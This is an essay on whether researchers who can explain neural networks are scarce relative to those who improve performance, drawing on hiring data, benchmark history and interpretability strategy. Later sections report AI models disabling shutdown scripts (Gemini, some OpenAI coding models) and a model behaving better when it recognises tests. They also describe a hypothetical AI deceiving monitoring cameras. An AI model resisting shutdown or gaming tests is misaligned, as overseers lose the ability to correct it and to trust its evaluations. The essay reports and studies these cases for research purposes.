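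The pay of a few celebrated researchers is even weaker evidence about either skill. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* criticises the belief in lone geniuses and cites a study of scientific papers from 1900 to 2011, in which larger collaborations consistently had more impact. If research on networks works the same way, a company that offers one person a fortune may be paying partly for their reputation. Lambert was still writing about "crazy compensation figures" in January 2026, but he didn't separate the pay of people who explain models from that of people who improve them.

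### Jobs in which explanation is the purpose

The number of working investigators also depends on how many jobs let them investigate. Lambert argued in 2023 that places where open research and science come first are "exceedingly rare". He said that even academically minded scientists who joined a company would end up serving its business, especially at a start-up. By his account, Google DeepMind assigned all its staff either to its main language model, Gemini, or to research useful for Gemini within a year. A member of Meta's language-model team told him that technical staff were supposed to spend about 70 per cent of their time on small improvements to the models.

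He had reason to notice, because he wanted a job where he could keep publishing. Of the employers he considered, he singled out the Allen Institute for AI for its strong commitment to finding out how language processing works, and he took a job there. Sebastian Ruder, another language researcher looking for work, made a similar observation the following year. The first trend he listed in NLP News' *Thoughts on the 2024 AI Job Market* was that research had become more applied.

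If they were right, many capable investigators may have been working as optimisers because those were the jobs available. But investigation can be done without open science. Anthropic keeps its models closed, and its interpretability team was hiring in 2026. Lambert's argument is also three years old and rests on one job search and conversations with people at other companies.

His more recent advice suggests that employers value the two skills together. In *Thoughts on the job market in the age of LLMs* (Interconnects, January 2026), he writes that junior researchers succeed through "an obsession with backing up claims". They want to know why a new idea improves a model, and when an evaluation score rises, they check whether it also rises in their own tests. Junior engineers succeed through an obsession with progress in both their own understanding and the model's performance. He considers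 senior people more valuable than either because they have more experience steering complicated projects.

Lambert also mentions that some companies recruit from the NanoGPT speedrunning community. Optimisers have a hiring advantage unrelated to how common their skill is, because their results are easy to check. A speedrunner can show an employer a verified record, such as cutting two seconds from the best time, and anyone can rerun the code. An investigator who has correctly explained a strange result has no comparable record to show. Lambert thinks a single excellent blog post can reveal rare understanding, but someone with the right knowledge has to read and judge it.

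### How many people and jobs there are

MATS, 80,000 Hours and BlueDot did not require their interviewees to say how many investigators they employed, and none of these organisations gives separate counts for the two skills. Even the total number of people working on AI safety is uncertain. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* calls Benjamin Todd's 2023 estimate the latest good one and asks for a reliable figure for 2026. A three-year-old estimate is a poor guide to a field that has grown so quickly since, and it wouldn't separate investigators from everybody else.

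More people are entering the field than one might expect during a shortage. The review forecasts that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in AI safety in 2026. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. But most of the fellows are junior, and some may work on policy research.

Vacancy counts are patchy as well. *Are there enough opportunities for AI safety specialists?*, an older and undated post, counted 72 research and engineering jobs on the 80,000 Hours board, six of which were only invitations to express interest. It found 28 entry-level jobs in the United States in the year it covered, compared with more than 65,000 new computer science graduates in 2019. If one graduate in a hundred had wanted such a job, there would have been about 23 graduates for every opening. In 2025, Barnes put the number of AI safety roles on the board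 at more than 300, but that figure includes every kind of work, so it can't show how much technical hiring grew.

These numbers suggest that beginners compete hard for places. They don't show whether the few experienced researchers could choose between several offers, as the second premise would predict.

Reading the job advertisements could give better evidence. Nearly half of the AI company jobs on the 80,000 Hours board called for information security skills, according to an analysis cited in the review of talent constraints. A similar count for investigative skill would need more judgement, because many employers want people who can both investigate models and improve them. Anthropic expects its pretraining engineers to improve algorithms and infrastructure, but also to "design, run, and analyze scientific experiments to advance our understanding of large language models". The advertisement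 for *Research Scientist, Open Ecosystem* accepts expertise in either "the science of deep learning" or "efficient algorithms for deep learning". Two readers could classify such jobs separately and check how often they agree. Recording when each job closed would also give a rough measure of how long the two kinds of post stay open.

### Whether investigators are scarce

Researchers who can explain neural networks are probably few in absolute terms. Anthropic's interpretability team had only 18 members in mid-2024, and a good share of their work was engineering. But without a count of people at the same level in both groups, the claim that such researchers are scarcer than those who can improve the networks' performance is based on impressions.

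The premise is mainly about unfilled demand, and the evidence for that differs by seniority. Employers seem to lack people who can choose a good question, design the experiments and supervise others. Two rounds of interviews and BlueDot's conversations support this, although small organisations may be short of such people only because they can't match industry salaries. There is no comparable sign of a shortage of beginners. If anything, employers have raised their requirements for juniors because they don't have time to train them.

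It is much less clear that employers are shorter of senior investigators than of senior optimisers. MATS and BlueDot spoke mainly to organisations concerned with safety, so they interviewed few employers whose main problem is lowering loss. In 2023 Lambert saw a severe shortage of people who could build language models, and in 2026 he still found senior staff hard to recruit. Anthropic's salary ranges are no higher for investigators than for optimisers. An employer's complaint about missing research taste doesn't show which group is scarcer. The difference will remain unproven until somebody compares how long the two kinds of senior post stay open at the same companies.

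Society may need more researchers who can explain neural networks than employers are willing to pay for. Lambert's and Ruder's accounts of applied research are consistent with this, but hiring data can't show how large any such gap is.

Much of the difficulty in hiring could come from failing to recognise able candidates. Employers told MATS that publications and interviews reveal little, and that they rely on people they know. This puts candidates who haven't worked with the right mentor at a disadvantage to equally able ones who have. Some fellowships also leave places unfilled while rejecting almost everyone who applies. Their organisers may be right that the rejected applicants aren't good enough, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that even the best assessment methods correlate only moderately with job performance, and reviewers with thousands of applications can spend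 very little time on each.

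## How training, publication and careers produce each skill

Employers can quickly check an optimiser's results, but usually not an investigator's. The third premise is that this difference affects which skills people learn.

Benchmarks make credit easy to assign because anyone can compare two scores. Conferences therefore accept papers largely on their scores, and universities hire largely on papers. Students see who gets hired and practise what those people did. Ten years later they supervise students and review papers themselves, and they reward the kind of work they know.

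*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, gives Hubinger's interpretation of what Olah believed, after long discussions between the two. According to the post, academic credit in machine learning comes from conference papers that set a new record on a benchmark or, less often, prove a theorem, and this credit decides who gets hired, promoted and tenured.

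Suppose two doctoral students each want to publish a paper within a year. One tries 20 changes to a network, each with a 10 per cent chance of beating the record, so he has an 88 per cent chance of at least one publishable result. The other has time for two investigations, each with an even chance of producing a clear explanation. Reviewers accept half of the clear explanations, so she has a 44 per cent chance of at least one paper. A cautious student would therefore try to improve networks rather than explain them, even though the second student may be the better scientist.

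### How benchmarks came to decide credit

Benchmarks spread because the earlier way of judging AI research had worked badly. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) reconstructs the history from 45 interviews, archives and an analysis of 90,000 papers. Until the mid-1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave large grants to a few laboratories and asked for little in return. Its programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work. According to a history DARPA commissioned, they looked for signs of nervousness in the researchers presenting it. Published papers didn't help much, because AI researchers rarely evaluated how well their systems performed, as two of them complained in 1988.

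In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager, proposed a competition in which DARPA would test researchers' speech-recognition programs on the same unseen recordings and award the grant to the most accurate. At the first contest, in 1987, a statistical program from the company BBN narrowly beat a program from Carnegie Mellon University that relied on hand-written rules. Linguists had dismissed the statistical method as "dumb engineering", but BBN's program won decisively the following year, when five more teams entered.

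People who defend benchmarks can point to this contest, which in two years settled a dispute that decades of argument had not. Benchmarks also helped newcomers. In the late 1980s a graduate student, David Aha, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Neural networks were once unfashionable. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson says it took striking results on a benchmark everyone understood to change people's minds, and that without such benchmarks this might have happened many years later. The best-known result came in 2012, when a network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points below any competitor's.

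*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Machine-learning researchers put test data on the internet, where everybody could adjust their systems to it. This worked even though statisticians had recommended locking test data away.

The defence seems right about methods and the people who improve them. Benchmarks made the field fairer for those people but did little for researchers who explain networks, because someone still has to read and judge their explanations.

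Early machine-learning papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed how a method learned as well as its final accuracy. Koch and Peterson also think the field lost something when tables of final scores largely replaced these curves. After 2013, papers on neural networks multiplied while the number of papers on other methods stayed about the same. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to careers, because the safest way to get credit was to make a small change to the best existing system. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of their work, adds that benchmarks and large networks reinforced each other, because benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which large networks were best at, and the networks were so opaque that reviewers found it hard to judge them in any other way.

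The paper counts end in 2018 and cover methods, not skills. Researchers had good reason to abandon other methods because neural networks worked better, and someone who moved from decision trees to neural networks could investigate either kind of model. This history explains why credit follows scores, but it doesn't measure how many investigators the field lost as a result.

### Explanations that reviewers accept

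*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) argued that strong results had come to excuse weak explanations. One of its examples is batch normalisation, a popular technique that rescales a network's activations during training. The paper that introduced the technique attributed its success to reducing "internal covariate shift", roughly the change in each layer's inputs as earlier layers learn, but never specified how to measure this shift. Other researchers repeated the explanation as fact, although some later work suggests that it may be wrong.

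In another example, researchers credited a series of improvements in language modelling to new architectures, but the gains had come from tuning. When Melis and colleagues tuned the hyperparameters of an ordinary design that had hardly changed since 1997, it beat the new ones. An ablation might have revealed the source of the gains earlier, but Lipton and Steinhardt thought that reviewers gave authors little reason to run one. A paper with three new components looks like more work than a paper with one, even if two of the three do nothing. When Lipton was a doctoral student, an experienced colleague told him that a paper needed more equations because they impress reviewers.

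Lipton and Steinhardt picked their examples to start a discussion, mostly from their own papers and those of established researchers, rather than sampling papers at random. They say their view that the problems were growing is speculation.

Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues (2019), in *HARK Side of Deep Learning*, describe how students learn to explain results after the fact. A supervisor asks several graduate students to improve a network. They try one change after another until the score rises enough to publish, then think of an explanation that fits. The paper calls this "grad student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the basic optimisation algorithm for neural networks. A student who works like this for five years learns a great deal about tuning but never has to make a prediction that could fail. *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning*, also from 2019, criticises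 the lack of hypothesis tests but doesn't base this on a count of papers.

Lipton and Steinhardt take the case against their own advice seriously. The network that won ImageNet in 2012 combined several techniques, some of which later proved unnecessary, and the paper describing it included no ablations. The runs were so expensive, and the result so important, that waiting for ablations might not have been worth it. Perhaps different people can also build new systems and explain them. That division of labour would be sensible if universities hired both groups, but a university that hires on benchmark records will mostly hire the builders.

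### What recent audits measured

These critiques are seven or eight years old. In 2026, 1,221 participants in an online event used AI coding agents to check papers from ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that they examined 2,226 papers, verified at least one claim in 51 per cent of them, and found at least one claim false or disputed in 23 per cent. However, an automated judge decided which claims had passed, and separate teams got conflicting results for 242 papers.

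*ReproBridge* (2026) reran the released code of 36 ICML papers and compared 1,463 published scores with the new ones. About 70 per cent matched. The other 30 per cent includes scores that differed, but also code that wouldn't run or needed too much computing power. The sample favours careful authors, because only 241 of the 742 papers it came from had released code and weren't purely theoretical.

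Neither project provides much evidence about investigative skill. In Nguyen's terms, they mostly test whether somebody can reproduce a result rather than an inference. *ReproBridge* leaves out stand-alone ablations, which are often the part of a paper closest to an explanation.

Other audits counted experimental habits directly, but in narrow fields. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) examined studies that predict which parts of a program contain bugs. Only 32 of the 83 studies with repeated measurements reported how much their results varied. Of 101 studies, 46 used significance tests, and 18 of those ran several tests without correcting for the number of tests. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (2025) discusses four earlier studies of false alarms in electronics manufacturing, none of which reported runs with more than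 one random seed.

Researchers sometimes have a reason for leaving out repeated runs. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), a paper on training AI research agents, says in its checklist answer about error bars that the team lacked the resources to repeat full training runs. That is a fair reason for not repeating the largest runs, but it leaves small improvements in doubt.

Nobody seems to have recently counted how often papers at the main conferences report several seeds, ablations or negative results, so it is not known whether the habits Lipton and Steinhardt criticised have become more or less common since 2018.

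### Changing what conferences reward

Gencoglu and colleagues proposed that reviewers judge a hypothesis and experimental design before anyone runs the experiment, and that the conference then publish the paper whatever the result. If reviewers accepted half of all such designs, the student with two investigations a year would have a 75 per cent chance of publishing a paper instead of 44 per cent, because negative results would count too. Some journals in other sciences already work this way. *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning* cites a study of 127 such papers in biomedicine and psychology, 61 per cent of which reported negative results.

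*Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) makes a related proposal, which would give researchers credit for finding mistakes. It mentions an ICML paper that won an award in 2022 for a method of training models without exposing private data. Carlini and colleagues replied that, according to statistical tests, the method protected privacy no better than a naive baseline. The paper had already received its award by then, and the conference had no regular place for them to publish their reply.

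NeurIPS, another leading conference, has begun to invite papers that confirm, qualify or fail to reproduce published claims, starting with its 2026 meeting. Researchers present these papers at the conference but publish them in a separate journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, so a hiring committee that counts NeurIPS papers might not count them.

Diaz-Rodriguez thinks reviewers would still reject much good investigative work. He imagines a small study of whether language models stick more closely to a topic as the prompt gets longer. The researchers predict a rising trend, find it in several models, and include a simpler network in which it should be absent. He expects reviewers to ask for longer prompts, newer models and a better benchmark score, none of which would test the idea. A large laboratory could meet these requests, but a doctoral student with one graphics card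 couldn't. The example is hypothetical, and Diaz-Rodriguez gives no figures on how often reviewers reject such papers. ICML did accept his own paper containing this criticism in 2026.

### Distill

Olah tried a different approach to the credit problem in 2017, when he and several colleagues launched Distill, an online journal. Hubinger describes it as an "adapter" between the usual way of evaluating research and the kind of research Olah wanted. Distill published visualisations of networks and clear explanations of known ideas, with interactive diagrams, and didn't require a record score. It also had the trappings of an academic journal, so that other researchers would cite its articles and universities would count them.

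The journal Distill stopped publishing in 2021. Its volunteer editors wrote that they were burnt out and that authors could often publish articles like Distill's themselves. They had also come to doubt the journal's premise that researchers would write many such articles once these counted towards a career. They concluded that the main obstacle was the enormous effort each article took and the unusual mix of scientific and design skill it required.

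The journal Distill offered academic credit for explaining networks, but few authors took it up. This is evidence that a lack of credit was not the only reason for the shortage of explanatory work. However, the credit may have been small, since faculty hiring committees might never have heard of Distill. The journal also required polished graphics, which researchers don't need in order to investigate a network. Distill was therefore an imperfect test of how many people could have explained networks if universities had rewarded them for it.

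After Distill closed, Olah's team at Anthropic published long interactive articles on its own website. The team's members didn't need a journal to get professional credit for this work, because explaining networks was already their job.

### Recruiting from other sciences

Olah also wanted to recruit people who already knew how to investigate. In Hubinger's account, the best candidates were neuroscientists, who trace circuits in animal brains, and systems biologists, who study how proteins affect one another. They know what evidence shows that a circuit does a particular job, and they are used to finding the same pattern in different places. Olah expected them to get funding, find experiments much easier to run, and make discoveries quickly because so few people had looked.

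A neuroscientist can record only a small fraction of the cells in a mouse's brain and may need months to test an idea. In an artificial network, she can record every unit, switch off any of them, and exactly repeat the experiment that same afternoon.

Physicists bring other habits to machine learning. *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning* describes how, before they look at the data, particle physicists work out what the established theory predicts and how small an effect they could detect. Machine-learning students rarely have to do either. Jared Kaplan came to machine learning from theoretical physics and helped lead the 2020 study that made scaling laws for language models widely known.

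Kaplan's case also suggests why recruiting scientists may add fewer investigators than one would expect. His study helped companies decide how to spend their computing budgets, and the same companies are willing to hire physicists to improve their models. Scientists from other fields can become investigators, as some on Anthropic's interpretability team have. But nobody seems to have counted how many tried and gave up, or how long the successful ones took to become independent. Those numbers matter because scientists who need no mentor would ease the limit on supervision.

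In the 2024 talk *Open problems in LLM Theory, DL theory, and the theory of theory*, Telgarsky listed reasons why people who work on the mathematical theory of machine learning switch to applied work. Telgarsky said that theory jobs are rare and the standards for getting one are close to random, whereas applied researchers know what counts, such as record scores, code and citations. Applied researchers also get results sooner. After Meta released its language model Llama, a group at Stanford took three days to build a useful variant, but a theorist may have to write a hundred pages before anyone can use the idea. Telgarsky blames senior theorists for these incentives and wants them to state the requirements for tenure explicitly.

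A theorist isn't necessarily an investigator, and many theorems don't predict anything about real networks. But someone who designs careful experiments faces a similar choice between work with unclear standards and work judged by a score.

### Mentored fellowships

A fellowship pays a junior researcher to work on one project under an experienced mentor. MATS began in late 2021 with a ten-week programme, after which some participants continued for several months. By 2026 the main part lasted twelve weeks, and MATS planned about 120 places and 100 mentors for that summer. That is about 1.2 fellows per mentor. Even if some mentors share a fellow, each has far fewer than the three juniors per senior in the earlier model, so more fellowships will require many more mentors.

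The Anthropic Fellows Program, which started in 2025, planned 10 to 15 places for its first group. Fellows worked for six months with a stipend, a computing budget and a mentor from the company. Later groups were larger and worked for four months. Anthropic has reported that more than 80 per cent of the first fellows produced papers and more than 40 per cent later joined the company full-time, which would be about five people in a group of the planned size.

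In 2024, MATS surveyed participants from its first four programmes. Of the 72 who answered, 78 per cent said they were working on AI alignment or control, whether in a job, in an internship or independently, and about 1 per cent were working on making AI more capable. Only 46 per cent of the former participants answered, so the true share working on alignment or control could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the roughly 85 others were, to 90 per cent, if all of them were. People who have left a field are probably less likely to answer a survey about it, so 78 per cent is more likely to be too high than too low.

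The answers also don't show how many people can investigate a network. Someone working on alignment independently may be living on a small grant while looking for a job, and someone with a full-time job may be writing training code. MATS found that 68 per cent had published alignment research, but the most common form was an internet forum post, which nobody has to approve first.

Placement figures also don't show how much a programme helped, and a better survey wouldn't fix this. A programme that accepts one applicant in thirty picks people who would probably have done well anyway. MATS could estimate its effect by following the applicants it only just rejected. If most of them were working as researchers two years later, the fellowship would have added little, however good its placement rate looked. Anthropic's figures have the same problem, because it chose its fellows and then decided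 which of them to hire.

The research that MATS fellows produce is better evidence of what they learn. Kantamneni and Engels led their autoencoder study as juniors in the program, so juniors can evidently do careful investigative work with a good mentor. But a few excellent papers don't show what the typical fellow learns.

### A lasting shortage or a lag

A quick rise in supply would count against the third premise, and the supply of junior researchers has risen. The first four MATS programmes had roughly 157 participants in about two years, and in 2026 MATS planned for nearly as many in a single summer. These people entered the field although university hiring still favours benchmark records, so that preference no longer keeps beginners out.

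Senior investigators take longer to train, so this part of the premise is harder to dismiss. People who entered MATS in 2022 have had about four years to become independent, while the much larger groups of 2025 and 2026 have had almost no time. Neel Nanda started working on interpretability under Olah at Anthropic in 2021 and was leading the team at Google DeepMind about two years later, but most researchers can't be expected to advance that quickly. If five years is more typical, the recent growth in fellowships won't ease the shortage of supervisors until around 2030.

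That looks more like a lag than a permanent shortage. The incentive argument is convincing for the 2010s, when researchers almost always needed a doctorate and got credit almost only for record scores. It has weakened since companies and charities began paying people to explain networks. But a lag can last for many years if demand keeps growing faster than people gain experience, as it did for engineers in Arrow and Capron's account.

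Fellowships may also bring back some of the old incentives. A fellow who has twelve weeks and then needs a job must have something to show at the end, so a quick project that is sure to produce a result is safer than a hard question that may produce nothing. If hundreds of former fellows have five years' experience by 2031 and employers still can't find people to choose projects and supervise others, the shortage will more likely be due to how fellowships train people than to how long these skills take to develop.

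## How the available staff shape research programmes

A shortage of investigators, who can explain neural networks, can change which research a laboratory does. Suppose a laboratory has two programmes. One trains models to refuse dangerous requests and measures progress with a score that any good engineer can work to improve. The other tries to find out why refusals sometimes fail, which takes experienced investigators. The managers value both equally and hire ten people a year, but eight of the ten best applicants are optimisers, who can improve performance, so eight people join refusal training and two join the other programme. The investigators may then recast their question as a score, because optimisers can help with "reduce the failure rate on these 500 requests" but not with "why do refusals fail?". A third programme has not started because nobody at the laboratory can lead it. A newcomer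 with a six-month grant picks the project most likely to produce something in that time.

All of this is plausible, but the laboratory's research could look the same for reasons unrelated to its applicants.

### Other limits on a research programme

A programme that tries to explain networks can also stay small because nobody funds it, its experiments need more computing power than the company will spare, the company wants every team to improve its products, or managers think the question is too hard. Each of these causes would need a different remedy.

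| What limits the programme | What would make it grow | What would make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Experienced investigators | A larger budget at the usual salaries |
| Money | A larger budget | More good applicants |
| Computing power | More processors | More investigators, who would wait for the same processors |
| Company strategy | New priorities at the top | More investigators, whom managers would assign to products |
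| Beliefs about what is tractable | A convincing early result | More investigators, whom managers would assign to other questions |

A funder could distinguish some of the reasons a laboratory neglects a question by offering it either two experienced investigators, with their salaries paid for three years, or computing power of the same value. A laboratory that is short of investigators would probably choose the investigators and assign them to the neglected question. If it chooses them but assigns them to its main model, it neglected the question because of strategy or belief.

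People move towards research that already looks promising, so counting the staff of different programmes won't show whether the staff led to the results or the results attracted the staff. Neel Nanda told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had always heard that neural networks were inscrutable, and found this depressing until he came across Chris Olah's work on image networks. Olah had found, for example, units that responded to curves, and Nanda thought it might be possible to explain everything important in a network. His interviewer estimated that the field had grown from a handful of people to perhaps hundreds in five years. In this case the staff followed a promising result, which is the reverse of what the fourth premise describes.

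### Selection for easy problems

John Wentworth's 2024 essay *The Field of AI Alignment* describes two fictional newcomers to the field, Alice and Bob. Alice works on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when nobody can check the answer. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to AI governance. Bob gets some small results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob's results don't help with any problem that is likely to matter, but they are much easier to see than their effect on humanity's survival.

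This selection could be strong. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between an easy problem and a hard one, and every six months funders renew the grants only of people with results. If that is 80 per cent of those on the easy problem and 20 per cent of those on the hard one each time, then after two renewals 32 people are still working on the easy problem and 2 on the hard one.

This could happen to brilliant researchers too, but skill affects it. If the people on the hard problem had an even chance of a result every six months, 12 or 13 of them would remain after two renewals, making up about 28 per cent of all the remaining researchers.

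Wentworth attributes the difference to skill. He describes another newcomer, Carol, who looks at the core of a hard problem, sees nowhere to start, turns back to something easier within seconds, and finds reasons for this afterwards. By his account, people with roughly the ability of a postdoctoral physicist see where to start, but the field has mostly recruited ordinary science students through university clubs for effective altruism. He has tried training people and found no substitute for years of technical study, so he would recruit physicists and let them form their own community.

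If he is right, the field neglects its hardest problems because it lacks people who can work on them, which is close to the fourth premise. But his evidence is thin. It comes from his own conversations and from ILLIAD, a theory conference whose participants had already chosen hard problems, so it can't show what physicists in general would do. He also assumes that most of the field works on the wrong problems.

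Rohin Shah, who has advised Google DeepMind's interpretability team, defends researchers' choice of tractable work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Nanda, Josh Engels and six colleagues, describes that team's strategy. Richard Ngo complained in a comment on the post that much of the field no longer even tries to solve alignment. Shah replied that some people believe modest steps can greatly reduce the risk, and that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from such steps. If researchers choose tractable problems for that reason, hiring physicists wouldn't change their minds.

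Nanda and his colleagues see the opposite fault in interpretability. They think researchers do too much curiosity-driven basic science because they enjoy it, and persist too long with ideas that lead nowhere. Both complaints could be true of different people, but neither Wentworth nor the DeepMind team has counted how many researchers each complaint describes.

### Fitting the problems to the people

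Wentworth would find different people to work on the hard problems. In 2022, other safety researchers argued for adapting the problems to the people already in machine learning. They wanted to give safety problems measurable targets, because the field is very good at improving a metric once someone has defined it.

A team that wants honest models, for example, could write 2,000 questions that a model can answer correctly but has some incentive to lie about, and publish them with a rule for scoring replies. Anyone in machine learning could then try to raise the score without first settling what honesty is. A computer can score the replies far more quickly and cheaply than human judges, and with less noise, so researchers can detect small improvements and build on them. Datasets also outlast methods. Hardly any technique from 2009 would help make a modern language model safer, but a good set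 of test questions from that year might.

The strategy depends on a small problem that resembles the large one. ImageNet worked well because methods that improved its scores usually helped with other visual tasks too. For some safety problems, critics doubt that anyone can build such a test. Suppose an AI system guards a warehouse, and its developers score it by whether the cameras show the goods in place. A system that learned to feed the cameras an old picture would get full marks. More cameras would help only until it learned to deceive those as well. This kind of tampering stopped Carol because it removes the feedback that researchers and training procedures rely on.

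*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* extends the objection to whole companies. One company will report how rarely its model uses bad language, another how submissive its model is, and a third that its model can't yet deceive people in tests. Without a theory of how these systems work, regulators can't tell which measurements matter. The essay gives no example of a regulator relying on the wrong measurement, though it is easy to imagine one doing so.

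The DeepMind team shares some of this worry, although it wants researchers to use scores. It recommends "proxy tasks", which are objective tests on today's models that should track progress towards a larger goal. It warns that a lie detector might get a perfect score by catching only models that openly write "I should lie now", and miss real deception. It advises researchers to keep asking how test scores could stop tracking the goal, and to change the test when that happens. Noticing this takes an investigator's judgement, so a benchmark reduces the need for investigators but doesn't remove it.

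Researchers can do well even on a test of understanding by other means. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that in Anthropic's auditing game, one team with a sparse autoencoder won so quickly that its New York member finished before its Pacific coast members started work. But according to the DeepMind post, the teams had access to a dataset with a small fraction of obviously suspicious documents, so some of the solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. Such a search might not work on a model whose developers hadn't planted anything.

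*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that selecting research by scores displaces research aimed at understanding altogether. Interpretability methods have to beat simpler methods that ignore a network's internals, so only research that does this survives, whether or not it explains anything. That could happen, but it depends on where the people who work on benchmarks come from. Explanatory research would lose half its staff if a new benchmark attracted 20 of the field's 40 investigators with the promise of quicker publications, but it would lose nobody if the benchmark instead attracted 200 optimisers from speech recognition.

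### A science of deep learning as safety research

Some safety researchers wanted a broader programme, a "science of deep learning", that would study how networks learn and what determines what they learn. They argued in 2022 that testing might not reveal deception. A model might be honest while one a hundred times larger has learned to deceive. If the larger model can recognise tests, it will pass them all and behave differently once people use it. Developers would be safer if they could predict from the data, architecture and training procedure that deception was likely, as engineers can calculate from a design that a bridge would fail.

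Supporters of one research programme argued that it could use researchers with no particular interest in AI safety, because universities already have many people who want to know why deep learning works and can publish papers about it. They treated this as a bonus rather than the main argument, but they were still recommending the programme partly because staff were available for it.

Critics objected that several academic fields had worked on these questions for years without settling them, so the programme was neither neglected nor tractable. They added that the programme might make models more capable, because someone who discovers that a network needs only some of its parts can remove the others and use the computing power this saves to run a larger network, which will perform better. Other researchers replied that explaining networks had been badly neglected because ordinary training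 worked so well, and that easy discoveries remained.

*AI as a science* acknowledges the danger and says that gains in capability would probably come first. In reply, a reader cited the Wright brothers, who found that much of the accepted knowledge about wings was wrong, collected their own data, and solved the problem of control once their glider was good enough. On this view, performance and control improve together. The evidence from deep learning so far supports the critics more, because the theory of learning rates has mostly helped researchers improve performance.

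If the critics are right that many able people have tried and failed, progress is slow because the questions are hard, not because too few people are working on them. Simon and colleagues are more hopeful. They expect a theory, which they call "learning mechanics", to predict average features of training, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They expect this partly because very different networks often end up alike. For instance, image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. If a result doesn't depend on the details of the architecture, a theory can leave those details out. They acknowledge that how similar two networks look inside depends on how researchers measure similarity.

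Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology. They hope learning mechanics will give interpretability exact definitions of terms such as "feature", and give regulators a clear description of what they are regulating. They respond to the objection that earlier attempts at a theory failed by pointing out that large modern networks, and the regularities visible only in them, are recent, and that researchers have since joined the field from physics, mathematics and neuroscience.

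*Quick Paper Review* is sceptical of this case. Deep learning engineers told the reviewer that such theories hadn't been useful for language models. The review treats the rules for scaling hyperparameters as a partial exception, but notes that people could have derived them by experiment or from toy models. It also points out that learning mechanics doesn't try to recover the algorithm inside any particular network, so nobody could use even a successful theory to audit one, which limits its value for safety.

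A commenter instead concluded that researchers should look for the explanation in the data, because the theory had failed to connect with the best language models. The reviewer replied that a well-known 2016 result had already shown this. Networks can fit random labels perfectly, so the network alone cannot explain why it does well on real ones.

This dispute concerns whether the work can succeed, and neither side blames a lack of staff. Simon and colleagues tell newcomers that undergraduate mathematics and some familiarity with deep learning are enough to start. They also advise newcomers to value understanding above record scores, and warn that this may mean "swimming against the current of academia". According to the review, all but three or four groups in independent AI safety gave up on deep learning theory long ago. The groups that gave up could perhaps have found theorists if they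 had wanted them.

### Interpretability at Google DeepMind

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind once aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In 2025 it announced that it had given up this aim to work on concrete safety problems, using proxy tasks to measure its progress. Nanda had been growing pessimistic about the ambitious approach since mid-2024, according to his MATS mentor profile, *Neel Nanda*.

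The team gives its experience with sparse autoencoders as one reason. It spent much of 2024 on them, but by its own account it learned little in the first six months about whether they could do what it hoped, and far more from the practical tests. The team also thinks there is more to investigate directly, because models now do things that safety researchers used to discuss only as possibilities.

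In a talk on the new strategy, Nanda drew on a case from Anthropic. The rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's tests had fallen to zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. A small team under Jack Lindsey found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this recognition, and when they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Autoencoders did no better here than the simpler method. The DeepMind team notes that the subtraction itself might have made the model misbehave, but doesn't believe it did.

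The new strategy still requires investigation. The team looked into reports that models sometimes disable a script that would shut them down. It gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned that it would be shut down before finishing them. Gemini sometimes disabled the script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. They tested this by stating in the instructions that shutdown took priority, and Gemini then always complied. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

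A shortage of researchers doesn't explain why the team changed course. Lewis Smith and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on its autoencoder study and also helped write the new strategy, so some of the same people now work towards a different goal. The team denies that it had to prove itself useful to Google and says it has a lot of autonomy. Outsiders can't check this, but researchers outside the AI companies had argued for a similar approach. Prestige may have influenced the earlier strategy. One long-standing critic said a "genius worship culture" around Olah had kept the ambitious approach dominant for years.

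The DeepMind team advises interpretability researchers to choose important problems on which their existing skills give them an advantage, and says it does the same. It thinks open-ended exploration takes more research taste than work on a fixed task, so it often recommends that early-career researchers set themselves a provisional task and revise it after a few days. Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic explores much more freely and uses such tasks mainly as a final check. The DeepMind team considers this justified for Lindsey's team but not for most of its own readers.

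This advice is the clearest link between research taste and choice of project in any of these accounts. If most researchers followed it, a field with many juniors and few experienced investigators would do more work on fixed tasks. Nanda has seen many juniors at work, having mentored about 50 former scholars according to MATS. But the DeepMind post doesn't report that he turned down any exploratory project because nobody could lead it.

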